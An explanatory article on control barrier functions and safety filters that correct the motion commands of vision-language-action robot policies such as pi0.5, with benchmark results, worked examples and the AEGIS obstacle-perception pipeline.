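# Control barrier functions and safety shields beneath vision-language-action robot policies

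## Robot policies that issue motor commands, and the filter placed beneath them

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that maps camera images, the robot's state and a written instruction to motion commands. The network does not guarantee that the motion is safe. A safety filter is a second, much smaller program between the policy and the motors. It checks each command and alters any that would take the robot out of the safe set, which contains the states a designer has declared acceptable. Many of these filters use a tool from control theory called a control barrier function. Strictly, a "shield" is a filter that either accepts a command or replaces it outright, though some papers call every safety filter a shield.

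### What the policy takes in and puts out

Much of the recent work on filters uses π0.5 (pronounced "pi oh five"), a policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe it in *π0.5*, the network receives images from the robot's cameras, the robot's configuration (joint angles, gripper pose and so on) and a task such as "put away the dishes". It first generates a short text naming a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the motion for it.

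The network learns by imitation. Training adjusts its weights until it assigns high probability to the motions in a large collection of robot demonstrations, and π0.5 also trains on data from the web and from many kinds of robots. Trained this way, the company's robots put dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket in homes that were not in the training data. But the training objective scores a motion by how closely it resembles a demonstrated one, with no separate term for collisions.

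The policy outputs motion as an action chunk, a short sequence of commands produced all at once. The exact format depends on the robot. *PhaseLoRA* (Guo, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the format for LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks used in much of the filter research. The policy receives the instruction and two camera views of 224 by 224 pixels, one of the scene and one from the wrist. Each command consists of seven numbers: three for the displacement of the end effector (the gripper), three for its rotation, and one that opens or closes it. Displacements are relative to the gripper's current position and go up to 5 cm along each axis. Rotations go up to half a radian, about 29 degrees. A chunk holds ten commands. In this set-up, the robot executes the first five, discards the rest and calls the policy again.

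Other set-ups use different command formats. Physical Intelligence's mobile robots take 18 or 19 numbers per command, covering two arms, grippers, a torso lift and a wheeled base, at 50 commands per second. The policies tested in *PACE* (2026) include NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which outputs 16 hand displacements per chunk, and a version of π0.5 that outputs 50 steps of joint motion. A filter written for hand displacements therefore will not fit every VLA policy without changes, and may need a conversion step first.

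The simulated experiments typically use twenty commands per second, so each command lasts 50 milliseconds and a chunk of ten lasts half a second. The obvious reason for chunks is that the policy is slow. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) timed π0.5 on a laptop and measured 343 milliseconds per call on the integrated graphics processor, almost seven command periods. A trimmed configuration reduced this to 177 milliseconds, still far too slow to call the policy for every command.

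A faster computer would not remove the problem by itself, at least for policies like these, because success can fall when the robot replans more often. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) tested this on LIBERO's suite of long tasks. With one training recipe, success was 80.8% when the robot executed all ten commands before the next call and 80.2% when it executed five, but it fell to 58.0% at two commands and 55.0% at one. *PACE* reports a smaller drop for GR00T N1.7, from 94.3% with a new call every eight commands to 88.1% with one every two.

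The drawback of chunking is that the robot runs each chunk open-loop, meaning that no new camera image influences its motion until the next call. If someone sets a cup down in the arm's path 0.1 seconds into a 0.5-second chunk, the arm carries out the remaining 0.4 seconds of motion without adjusting for the cup.

### From a command to a moving arm

A motor cannot execute a command such as "two centimetres left", so a low-level controller, an ordinary control program with no learning in it, translates the command into signals the motors can use. On the real robot arm of *FurnitureBench* (2023), a benchmark for furniture assembly, the controller receives a hand command ten times a second and computes joint torques a thousand times a second, so each command covers a hundred torque updates.

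The torque depends on the gap between where the hand is and where it should be, so a distant goal can produce a violent jerk. The *FurnitureBench* controller avoids this by dividing the distance into small intermediate steps and clipping any displacement to 10 cm. These safety measures protect against instability but use no information about obstacles. Black and colleagues write that simple controllers on Physical Intelligence's mobile robots pull the joints toward their targets "without any additional trajectory planning or collision detection", so if the network outputs a motion through a vase, the arm will attempt it.

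A second gap is that the seven numbers in a LIBERO-format command describe only the hand. The simulated arm, a Franka Panda, has seven joints, but six numbers fix the hand's position and orientation, so the same hand motion can occur with many different motions of the elbow and forearm. The controller determines which one occurs.

### Why a finished task can still be an accident

In an example from Agarwal, a robot picks up a dish as instructed, but its forearm knocks over and breaks a nearby glass on the way. The instruction covered only the dish, and the usual success measure checks only whether the dish ends up where it should, so the episode counts as a success.

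*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeLIBERO, a benchmark built around this gap. The arm rarely has anything to bump into in the original LIBERO scenes, so SafeLIBERO adds obstacles such as moka pots, wine bottles and milk cartons, some close to the target object and others farther off in the arm's path. It has 32 scenes and 1,600 episodes, and it scores collisions separately from task success. In one example, π0.5 puts the orange juice in the basket but hits an obstacle along the way, so the episode counts as both a success and a collision.

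Agarwal reused these scenes with hazards that mostly move during the episode. The unfiltered policy completed 62.93% of episodes and disturbed the hazard in 65.62%. Its safe-success rate, the share of episodes completed without disturbing the hazard, was only 29.35%, so more than half of the completed episodes involved a disturbance. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, ran π0.5 on SafeLIBERO under a somewhat different protocol and found the same pattern, with 49.1% success and 18.3% safe success.

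These numbers do not estimate how often a VLA policy would hit things in a kitchen, because the obstacles were deliberately placed in the way. Agarwal's collision criterion is also strict, flagging any episode in which the hazard shifts by more than a millimetre in total, whether or not the robot touched it. The unfiltered policy's rate drops to 53.85% if only episodes with recorded contact between robot and hazard are counted. That is still high enough to show that a success rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

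The same thing happened on a physical arm. In 16 unfiltered episodes in which a person carried a bottle or box into the arm's path, Agarwal's robot completed the placement 13 times and touched the hazard 11 times, so it must have done both in at least eight episodes. The sample is small, but the overlap does not depend on simulated physics.

A VLA policy can find its target and still fail to avoid obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that such a policy has no input that represents free space, only images from which it may or may not have learned to infer it. They trained a version of π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of placing a banana in a bowl, none with obstacles. On a cluttered table, it completed the task but collided with several objects on the way.

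### The filter as a separate layer

Control engineers faced this problem long before VLA policies existed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general remedy, run time assurance, which splits the control system into one part that pursues the task and another that only keeps the system safe.

Their leading example is Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, which the air force had fitted less than two years before, detected the impending crash, rolled the wings level, and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed only the state of the aircraft and a reliable recovery maneuver,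 with no model of the pilot.

A filter beneath a VLA policy takes in the robot's current state and the nominal command, which is the command the policy issued, and outputs the command the robot will execute. For a robot arm, the state includes its joint positions and an estimate of where the obstacles are. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the filter's first priority is to keep the system within its safety constraints. Its second is to stay as close to the nominal command as those constraints allow.

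A safety filter has to intervene while it can still prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. The safe set therefore has to exclude states from which an accident is unavoidable.

AEGIS, which Hu and colleagues built on top of the VLA policy π0.5, is by their account the first system to combine control barrier functions with a VLA model. Before the motion starts, a vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, and a detector and depth cameras locate it. The filter then checks each command the policy outputs against that object and passes the command through unchanged if there is no problem.

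On a workstation, the check took AEGIS 0.356 milliseconds on average, about one forty-seventh of the time the policy needed. Agarwal's more elaborate filter, which guards five parts of the arm, finished within 2.2 milliseconds on a laptop processor 99% of the time. A filter this fast can check every command just before the robot executes it, so it can react in the middle of a chunk if its information about the scene is up to date. On the physical arm that Wilkinson and colleagues used, the policy ran ten times a second and the filter 150 times.

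The filter keeps each command as close as possible to the one the policy issued, but the corrections can add up over many commands. In Agarwal's cluttered scenes, the filter changed roughly a quarter of all commands.

The main attraction of a separate layer is that it leaves the policy's weights alone. The alternative is to train avoidance into the policy, for example with collision-free demonstrations or with penalties during reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues object to the computing cost of retraining, which seems to me the weaker half of the case

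Guo and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter for π0.5 on one LIBERO suite in about 24 hours on a single graphics card, although reinforcement learning would take more compute. Data is scarcer than compute. Agarwal notes that training on demonstrations works only if the demonstrations represent the hazard, and nobody can record a demonstration for every object that might turn up on a table. A filter can handle a hazard that a person or program designates at run time.

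The other attraction is that the constraint is explicit. An engineer can write down "the gripper stays outside this volume", log at every step how close the robot came to breaking the rule, and find the step at which it failed. Engineers cannot do this with network weights. Hobbs and colleagues add that checking the filter does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they change the controller. This is a considerable advantage for VLA policies, which developers often retrain and replace.

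Hobbs and colleagues present run time assurance as a way to raise confidence in a system, but say that it does not replace having some confidence in the main controller. They also warn that a guarantee holds for a model of the system, and lapses when the real system departs far enough from the model. For a robot arm, the model includes the obstacles. If the filter's estimate of a glass's position is off by ten centimetres, the filter will keep the arm away from an empty patch of table instead of the glass.

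### Adjusting a command or replacing it

One of the two main ways a filter can intervene is to adjust the command. It replaces the nominal command with the nearest one that satisfies a barrier condition, which limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe set. In the example of the dish and the glass, the hand would keep moving toward the dish, but more slowly or along a slightly different line, so that the forearm clears the glass. Hobbs and colleagues cite the smoothness of such corrections as one reason run time assurance is growing more popular.

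Shields, in the strict sense, either accept a command or replace it. A shield relies on a backup, a manoeuvre that engineers already trust, such as braking to a halt. In a common version, the shield predicts whether the backup would still work after the robot had carried out the proposed command. If so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over. Auto GCAS works this way, with a roll and pull-up as its backup. In the example of the dish and the glass, the arm would stop short and the dish would stay where it was until the policy issued an acceptable command. This is a blunter way to intervene, but the designer doesn't have to work out a correction for every situation.

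The families overlap somewhat. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review, uses one framework to compare model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, which accept or replace commands, with a barrier method that also relies on a backup manoeuvre. It compares them by the set of situations in which each leaves the nominal command unchanged.

The filters that Hu, Agarwal, Wilkinson and their colleagues built for π0.5 all adjust commands, even though Agarwal calls his a shield.

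## The barrier condition and how it corrects a command

The filters that Hu, Agarwal, Wilkinson and their colleagues placed beneath π0.5 protect different parts of the robot and locate obstacles in different ways, but they all use the same inequality. It limits how fast the robot may approach danger, and the limit tightens as the robot gets closer.

### Safety as a single number

A designer starts with a function h that turns the robot's state into one number: positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a gripper near an obstacle, the obvious choice is clearance. Draw a circle around each (a sphere, in three dimensions), add the two radii to get a combined radius R, and set

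h = (distance between the centres) − R

Adding the radii lets the designer treat the gripper as a point and the obstacle as a larger circle. The safe set contains every state with h ≥ 0, and its boundary contains those with h = 0.

The safe set is forward invariant if a robot that starts in it never leaves. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) define safety this way in their overview, *Control Barrier Functions*. They trace the idea to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs, in which safety means that bad things do not happen and liveness means that good things eventually do. The definition does not require the robot to do its task, so a robot that never moves satisfies it.

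### Nagumo's theorem, and a limit on the rate of approach

In 1942, Mitio Nagumo published a paper in German on when the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given region. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) is an English version for the engineers who now rely on it. In modern notation, Nagumo's theorem is that the region h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of its boundary, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes over time. The theorem places no condition on the interior because a trajectory can leave the region only by crossing the boundary.

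This intuition can fail in two ways, and the robotics theorems include conditions to rule out both. For example, a point moving left along a line at constant speed will leave the safe set x ≥ 0. If h = x³ describes that set, ḣ = 3x²·ẋ is zero at x = 0, so the test passes even as the point leaves. To rule this out, the gradient of h must be nonzero on the boundary.

The other gap arises when velocity changes too abruptly with position. If ẋ = −√|x|, a point at x = 0 can either stay there forever or slide left along x = −t²/4. Nagumo distinguished regions in which some solution stays from regions that no solution leaves. He showed that a region of the first kind is also of the second if the velocity just outside it differs from the velocity at the nearest point inside by no more than a certain bound. Control theorists get the same guarantee by requiring a Lipschitz controller, whose command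 changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state.

The word "barrier" came from optimisation, and in the 2000s researchers began using it in verifying hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) gives a way to prove, without computing every possible trajectory, that a finished system can never reach an unsafe region. The certificate is a function B that is positive on the unsafe region, zero or negative on all starting states, and never increasing where B = 0. Finding such a function is hard because the set of valid ones is not convex. The paper also gives a stricter version in which B may not increase anywhere. This lets a computer search for B by convex optimisation but rejects some safe systems.

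A certificate verifies a system that already has a controller, whereas a filter has to choose a command. Early versions for control, as Ames and colleagues recount in their 2019 overview, required a command with ḣ ≥ 0 at every safe state. The gripper could then never move closer to the obstacle, so it could not pick up a cup standing beside a vase. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 only on the boundary lets the gripper approach at full speed but forces it to stop abruptly there, and controllers built this way can chatter, switching rapidly back and forth.

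Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, settled on a condition between these two:

ḣ ≥ −α·h

Here α is a positive number, the barrier gain. Far from the obstacle, h is large and the condition permits a fast approach. The permitted speed falls as h shrinks, and at h = 0 the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0, as in Nagumo's theorem. When α is constant, there is also a direct proof that h never becomes negative. The derivative of e^(αt)·h is e^(αt)·(ḣ + α·h), which is at least zero under the condition, so e^(αt)·h never decreases. Therefore h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which shrinks but never reaches zero if h starts positive. With α = 5 per second, the clearance after any 0.2 seconds is at least 37% of what it was at the start of that interval.

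The general theory replaces the number α with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero. Ames and colleagues proved that this version is both necessary and sufficient when the safe set is closed and bounded and has a well-behaved boundary. If any control law can keep the robot in the set, then h satisfies the condition for some such function. This result does not extend to a particular number α that an engineer picks, which can rule out safe motions.

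The condition is also useful outside the safe set. If the gripper is 1 cm too close, h = −0.01 m, and α = 5 requires ḣ ≥ 0.05 m/s, so the gripper must back away at 5 cm per second or faster.

### From the condition to a command

To turn the condition into a test on commands, the filter needs a model of how commands move the robot. The standard form is ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u, where x is the state, u the command, f the change that happens without any command, and g the effect of the command. The chain rule then gives

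ḣ = L_f h + L_g h · u

The first term, L_f h, is the rate at which h would change anyway. The second contains L_g h, a row of numbers that measures how strongly each component of the command pushes h up or down. (The L stands for Lie derivative, the rate of change of a function along a flow.) At any given instant the state is fixed, so the filter can compute both terms, and the barrier condition becomes a linear inequality in u:

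L_g h · u ≥ −α·h − L_f h

The commands that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of all possible commands. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, at least one available command satisfies the inequality.

A filter wants the acceptable command closest to the nominal one, so it solves a quadratic program (QP):

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to L_g h · u ≥ −α·h − L_f h

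With a single condition and no limits on the command, the answer needs no solver. Write a for L_g h and b for the right-hand side. If a·u_nom ≥ b, the nominal command already satisfies the condition and goes through. Otherwise the closest acceptable command lies on the flat boundary, and the shortest way there runs perpendicular to it, along a. The amount follows from substituting u_nom + λa into a·u = b and solving for λ, which gives

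u = u_nom + a · max(0, b − a·u_nom) / ‖a‖²

The numerator is the shortfall, the amount by which the nominal command misses the condition. The correction goes to zero with the shortfall, so the filter turns on and off without a jump in the command. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the command from a QP that combines a barrier with a task objective is Lipschitz in the state, as the invariance theorem requires.

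Hu and colleagues solve this QP for the hand's velocity, with the policy's translational and rotational velocities as the nominal command. Wilkinson and colleagues solve it for the seven joint velocities, with one barrier condition for each of many points on the arm. A matrix called the Jacobian links the two descriptions by converting joint velocities into the velocity of a given point. Wilkinson and colleagues also make the QP track the policy's planned path. A penalized slack variable lets the arm fall behind this path, but the barrier conditions have no slack.

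### A worked example

In this example, the gripper is at (0, 0) and the centre of an obstacle is at (0.10, 0), in metres. Their combined radius is 0.07 m, so the clearance is h = 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03 m. The policy commands a velocity of (0.25, 0.10) m/s, which is mostly toward the obstacle and partly sideways.

The gripper moves at the commanded velocity, so f = 0 and L_g h is the unit vector pointing from the obstacle to the gripper, a = (−1, 0). The nominal command gives ḣ = −0.25 m/s. With α = 5, the condition is ḣ ≥ −5 × 0.03 = −0.15. The shortfall is 0.10, and the formula gives (0.25, 0.10) + 0.10 × (−1, 0) = (0.15, 0.10). The filter slows the approach and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. With α = 10, the limit is −0.30, which the nominal command already satisfies, so the filter changes nothing.

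The α = 10 filter still prevents a collision. If the policy keeps commanding the same velocity and the filter recomputes every 50 milliseconds, the α = 10 filter leaves the first command unchanged and starts correcting at the second, when the clearance has fallen to 17.6 mm. The gripper then curves around the obstacle and clears it by about 1.5 mm. With α = 5, the filter intervenes earlier and the gripper clears the obstacle by about 4.6 mm.

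The table shows the α = 5 filter over half a second. The last column shows what happens if the filter runs only once, when the policy delivers a new chunk, and the robot holds (0.15, 0.10) m/s for the whole chunk.

| Time (s) | Command, recomputed every 50 ms (m/s) | Clearance, recomputed (mm) | Clearance, first command held (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.150, 0.100) | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.1 | (0.101, 0.118) | 17.2 | 15.6 |
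| 0.2 | (0.096, 0.146) | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | (0.133, 0.167) | 6.6 | −7.4 |
| 0.4 | (0.200, 0.153) | 5.2 | −13.4 |
| 0.5 | (0.250, 0.100) | 4.9 | −14.1 |

With regular updates, the filter reduces the gripper's forward speed and increases its sideways speed until the gripper has rounded the obstacle. At half a second, it passes the policy's command through unchanged. With a single update, the gripper hits the obstacle after 0.22 seconds, because the state changed after the filter computed a command that was correct at the time.

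### Commands that stay fixed between updates

The invariance theorem assumes that the command responds continuously to the state, but a digital controller computes a command and holds it until the next computation. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that the guarantee would hold only if the computer solved the QP "infinitely fast", and that a real filter certifies only the first instant of each interval. They add that the approximation has worked on many real robots, especially with short intervals.

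How short is short enough? Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derived conditions that a filter can check once per interval and that keep the robot safe throughout it. In the notation used here, the sharpest of the conditions they could rank by proof is

ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)·h + ½·T·η

where T is the length of the interval, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and η bounds how quickly ḣ can fall while the command stays fixed. Matching this with the original condition shows two changes. The gain α becomes γ/T, so it may not exceed 1/T, and the filter has to keep a margin of ½·T·η in reserve.

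For the gripper the margin is zero, because a point that moves in a straight line at a constant speed approaches a fixed circle at an ever slower rate. That leaves only the limit on the gain, which is 20 at 50 milliseconds, so α = 5 and α = 10 are both fine. For a command held for half a second the limit is 2, and α = 5 breaks it. To run the filter once per chunk, a designer would have to set α = 2, which changes the command to (0.06, 0.10) and leaves at least 15 mm of clearance throughout. Holding a command for a whole chunk can therefore be safe, but here the gripper would have to approach at less than a quarter of the speed the policy commanded.

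The margin matters once the filter commands joints. When a joint turns at a constant 1 radian per second, a hand half a metre away moves along an arc and accelerates toward the joint at 0.5 m/s². With T = 0.05 and α = 5, the margin keeps the hand 2.5 mm further from the obstacle than the ideal theory would. With T = 0.5 and α = 2, the extra distance is more than 6 cm, and the hand can no longer reach much of a cluttered table. Breeden and colleagues show that their margin is at most half the size of one that follows from bounding the drift in the original condition. In their simulations, a wheeled robot and a spacecraft completed missions under the new conditions that they could not complete under an older, more conservative one.

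Another approach is to predict where the robot will be at the next update and compare the value of h there with its current value. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) does this, with a small added term to cover the time between samples. The prediction generally makes the condition nonlinear in the command, and Brunke and colleagues note that this slows the filter, because it no longer solves a simple QP.

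A safety filter can fail even when it updates frequently. Brunke and colleagues simulated a model fitted to a quadrotor's flight data, with an elliptical safe set over position and velocity and a filter that ran a thousand times a second, and the system still left the safe set. The filter failed because L_g h is zero in their model whenever the velocity is zero. At such a state no command changes ḣ, so every command satisfies the condition and the filter passes the nominal command through, however bad it is. Near such states, even very large commands can satisfy the condition. Their remedies include adding a term that pulls the command toward a trusted backup controller whenever L_g h gets small, and replacing the ellipse with several constraints with flat boundaries, for which L_g h is never zero. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024)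 also combines several barrier functions, and adds an upper bound on the sampling time.

An arm has states like this too. When it is stretched out straight, no joint can, at that instant, move the hand along the line of the arm, so none of the filter's commands affect the clearance to an object just beyond the fingertips.

### Torques and limited brakes

In the example, the gripper slowed from 0.25 to 0.15 m/s instantly. Real motors produce torque, which causes acceleration, so velocity changes only gradually. When the command is a torque and the barrier depends only on position, L_g h is zero everywhere and the command first appears in the second derivative, ḧ. Such a constraint has relative degree two. The condition above then cannot filter torques, because at each state it accepts either all of them or none.

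The usual fix, which Ames and colleagues describe in their 2019 overview, applies the barrier idea twice. Define a new function ν = ḣ + p₁·h, which is non-negative exactly when the original condition holds with gain p₁. Then require ν̇ ≥ −p₂·ν. Written out, this becomes

ḧ + (p₁ + p₂)·ḣ + p₁·p₂·h ≥ 0

and the torque appears in it, so a QP can enforce it. The guarantee now also needs ν ≥ 0 at the start. The gripper must begin outside the obstacle and must not already be approaching too fast. At 3 cm of clearance and an approach speed of 0.25 m/s, this requires p₁ ≥ 0.25/0.03, or about 8.3 per second. With p₁ = 5 the gripper has already broken the condition before the filter issues its first command.

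A higher gain admits the state but requires harder braking. With p₁ = 8.3, following the limit exactly requires an initial deceleration of about 2.1 m/s², twice what steady braking over the whole 3 cm would require. If the hand can decelerate at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 6.25 cm to stop from 0.25 m/s, so no command can stop it within the 3 cm available.

The designer therefore has to shrink the safe set until the motors can keep the robot inside it. One method is to choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking, and define h as the smallest clearance the robot would reach during it. For straight-line braking at a deceleration a_max, h is the distance to the obstacle minus v²/(2·a_max), and the gripper above has h = 0.03 − 0.0625 = −0.0325 m. Ames and colleagues show that this construction gives a valid barrier function under fairly mild conditions. When no formula exists, a computer has to simulate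 the manoeuvre and estimate the gradient numerically, which takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables. In 2016 Ames and colleagues still described barrier functions for limited actuators and relative degree two or more as an open question.

Wilkinson and colleagues avoid much of this by commanding joint velocities and leaving torques to the low-level controller. Their guarantee holds on the real arm if that controller tracks the commanded velocity closely enough. If the hand in the example took 50 milliseconds to slow evenly from 0.25 to 0.15 m/s, it would travel 2.5 mm further than with perfect tracking. That is within the 4.6 mm the α = 5 filter had to spare, but more than the 1.5 mm the α = 10 filter had.

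### When no command satisfies every condition

A robot among several obstacles has a barrier condition for each, and the QP must satisfy all of them. Each condition rules out some commands, and sometimes no command satisfies every condition.

If the robot takes velocity commands, starts in the safe set and faces only stationary obstacles, the barrier conditions cannot conflict, because stopping the robot gives ḣ = 0 for every obstacle and satisfies them all. Conflicts can arise when, for example, an obstacle moves, the robot starts outside the safe set, or the motors cannot cancel the robot's momentum in time.

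Suppose the hand is in a gap, with a fixed wall 5 mm to its left and an object 10 mm to its right that is sliding toward it at 0.10 m/s. With α = 5, the object's condition requires the hand to move left at 0.05 m/s or faster, while the wall's condition allows at most 0.025 m/s in that direction. Moving up or down does not affect either clearance at that instant, so the QP has no solution even though the hand has touched nothing.

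By Farkas' lemma, conditions of the form aᵢ·u ≥ bᵢ have no common solution exactly when some non-negative weights make the weighted sum of the aᵢ zero and the weighted sum of the bᵢ positive. In the gap, the two vectors point in opposite directions and cancel with equal weights, while the right-hand sides, 0.05 and −0.025, add up to 0.025, so no command satisfies both conditions. Limits on motor speed add inequalities of the same kind to the QP. If a hand can retreat at only 0.3 m/s and an object approaches at 0.5 m/s, no command will satisfy all the conditions once the object gets close.

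An unsolvable program does not prove that a collision is coming. In the gap, the two right-hand sides add up to 0.10 − 0.015·α, which is no longer positive once α reaches about 6.7. The same hand then has an acceptable command, drifting left at a little over 0.03 m/s. It might also escape upward if the objects are small. The condition covers only the present instant, so a filter can have no acceptable command while an escape route exists, or find one at every step while the robot drifts into a corner. Deployed systems need a rule for when the program has no solution, and designers' choices range from freezing the arm to relaxing the barrier.

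### The smallest change depends on the ruler

The QP finds the command "closest" to the nominal one, but Brunke and colleagues note that closeness depends on the chosen distance measure. The choice hardly mattered in the example because both components of the command were velocities in metres per second. It matters more for a hand command, which mixes translation with rotation.

Suppose that the gripper holds a spatula whose tip is 20 cm from the wrist, and that the tip must approach an obstacle 0.10 m/s more slowly. The filter can slow the wrist, slow the rotation that swings the tip forward, or do both. If it measures translation in metres per second and rotation in radians per second, the smallest correction takes 0.096 m/s off the wrist and almost nothing off the rotation. If it measures translation in centimetres per second instead, the smallest correction barely slows the wrist and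 takes 0.5 radians per second off the rotation. The choice of units therefore changes how the robot moves, and the second correction will disrupt a task such as pouring or turning something far more than the first.

Designers control how the filter distributes its correction by assigning a weight to each component of the command. They give large weights to the components that matter to the task, so the filter makes most of its correction in the others. The weights don't change the barrier condition, so every choice is equally safe. The objective Hu and colleagues give is the unweighted squared difference between the original and corrected commands, each a single vector of translational velocity, rotational velocity and the gripper command.

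### What the word "guarantee" assumes

Hu and colleagues claim "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees" for their filter. The theorem behind the claim is sound, but it is conditional. On SafeLIBERO, the filter by Wilkinson and colleagues raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. It rests on the same theorem, so in the remaining 8.8% at least one of the conditions presumably failed. The conditions are these:

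1. The filter knows the exact state of the robot and the exact shape and position of every obstacle. An obstacle that is 5 mm larger than the filter's model of it would wipe out the clearance of the α = 5 filter in the example. Wilkinson and colleagues state a weaker requirement, that the estimated shape must always contain the real one, and whether cameras can deliver that is a question of its own.

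2. The robot starts inside the safe set, and with torque control it also starts slowly enough. If a person puts a cup down so close that h is already negative, the theorem promises only that the robot will move back toward safety.

3. The model of the robot's motion is accurate. Small errors need not be disastrous, since Ames and colleagues show that the condition pulls the robot back after noise or modelling errors have pushed it out, and Xu and colleagues extended the theory to perturbed dynamics. But the robot may touch the obstacle before it returns.

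4. The filter updates continuously, or fast enough for its gain and with a margin for what happens in between. Delay counts as well. If the filter works from a position that is 50 milliseconds old, a hand moving at 0.25 m/s is 12.5 mm further along than the filter assumes.

5. The program has a solution at every step, within the limits of the motors, and the command actually influences h.

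## Turning camera images into a keep-out region

To evaluate h, a filter needs the position and shape of each obstacle. A simulator can supply both exactly, but a robot in a kitchen has only camera images. Software must identify the obstacles in view, locate them in space and enclose them in keep-out regions, which are volumes the robot may not enter. AEGIS (Hu et al., December 2025) does this with a chain of existing tools, much of which later filters have reused.

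### From a name to an ellipsoid

AEGIS builds its keep-out region before the robot moves. It first gives the instruction and a picture of the scene to a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. Hu and colleagues used Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5V. AEGIS prompts the model to name exactly one object, other than the robot, that is most likely to obstruct the motion. The reply must be only a name that includes a colour and an object type, and the prompt lists names to use where one applies.

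AEGIS passes the name to GroundingDINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. GroundingDINO returns several rectangles, each with a confidence score, and AEGIS keeps the one with the highest score.

AEGIS then uses depth cameras to turn the rectangle into points in space. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 200 pixels, and a pixel lies 40 pixels to the right of the image centre. If the depth there is 1 metre, the point lies 40/200 × 1 m = 20 cm to the right of the camera's axis. AEGIS does this for every pixel in the rectangle and converts the results to a shared coordinate system to form a point cloud. One camera captures only the near side of an object, so AEGIS merges the clouds from two cameras, one of them placed behind the scene.

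A rectangle around a bottle also contains bits of table and wall, so the point cloud needs cleaning. AEGIS drops points outside the workspace, discards the 20% of the rest that are farthest from their centre, and keeps the largest cluster of what remains. It then computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains every point in that cluster.

The ellipsoid can be too large or too small. For a milk carton measuring 7 × 7 × 20 cm, the smallest enclosing ellipsoid has 2.7 times the carton's volume and rises more than 7 cm above its top, which is safe but wastes space. The 20% cut can make the ellipsoid too small, because AEGIS makes the cut even when the cloud contains no stray points. For a can 7 cm wide, with depth points spread evenly over its side, the cut removes the top and bottom tenths. The ellipsoid around the rest still reaches above the can, but at the height of the rim it is only 85%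 as wide as the can, so the rim sticks out of the keep-out region by about 5 mm. A mug's handle is probably covered even less well, since most of its points lie far from the centre.

### A plane between two ellipsoids

AEGIS also encloses the gripper in an ellipsoid, with semi-axes (half-lengths) of 6, 12 and 11 cm. The distance between two ellipsoids has no simple formula, so AEGIS places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measures how far beyond it the obstacle's ellipsoid lies. Let n be the unit vector perpendicular to the plane and pointing toward the obstacle. The formula that Hu and colleagues give for h then rearranges to

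h = n·(c_o − c_g) − s_g(n) − s_o(n)

where c_o and c_g are the centres of the obstacle's and the gripper's ellipsoids, and s_o(n) and s_g(n) are the distances each extends from its centre in the direction n. If h is positive, the plane separates the ellipsoids and they cannot overlap. Different planes give different values of h, and the largest is the true distance between the ellipsoids.

A plane with a fixed direction would act as a wall across the whole workspace, and the gripper could never pass the obstacle. AEGIS therefore adds the plane's direction to the state as a virtual variable. The QP solves for how fast the plane turns along with how fast the gripper moves, so the plane turns as the gripper goes past the obstacle.

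The carton's ellipsoid extends 6.1 cm sideways, and the gripper's centre is 15 cm from the carton's centre at the same height. If the gripper is turned so that it extends 6 cm toward the carton, h = 15 − 6 − 6.1 = 2.9 cm. If it is turned so that it extends 12 cm toward the carton, h = 15 − 12 − 6.1 = −3.1 cm and the ellipsoids overlap. A robot could often get past an obstacle just by turning its wrist. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues locked the gripper's orientation for every policy they compared, so it could move but not rotate. They expect that allowing rotation would raise task success considerably by letting the robot through narrow gaps.

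### What Theorem 1 assumes

The paper's safety claim rests on Theorem 1, which assumes accurate safety assessment, precise filtering of the point cloud, and a complete representation of the obstacle, so that the two ellipsoids strictly enclose the obstacle and the end effector. Under these assumptions, no part of the end effector will collide with the obstacle.

Hu and colleagues' proof relies on earlier work on ellipsoids showing that h is a valid barrier function. The robot starts with h above zero, and the QP enforces the barrier condition with a gain of α = 10, so h never becomes negative and the ellipsoids never meet. The gripper and the obstacle are inside their ellipsoids, so they never meet either.

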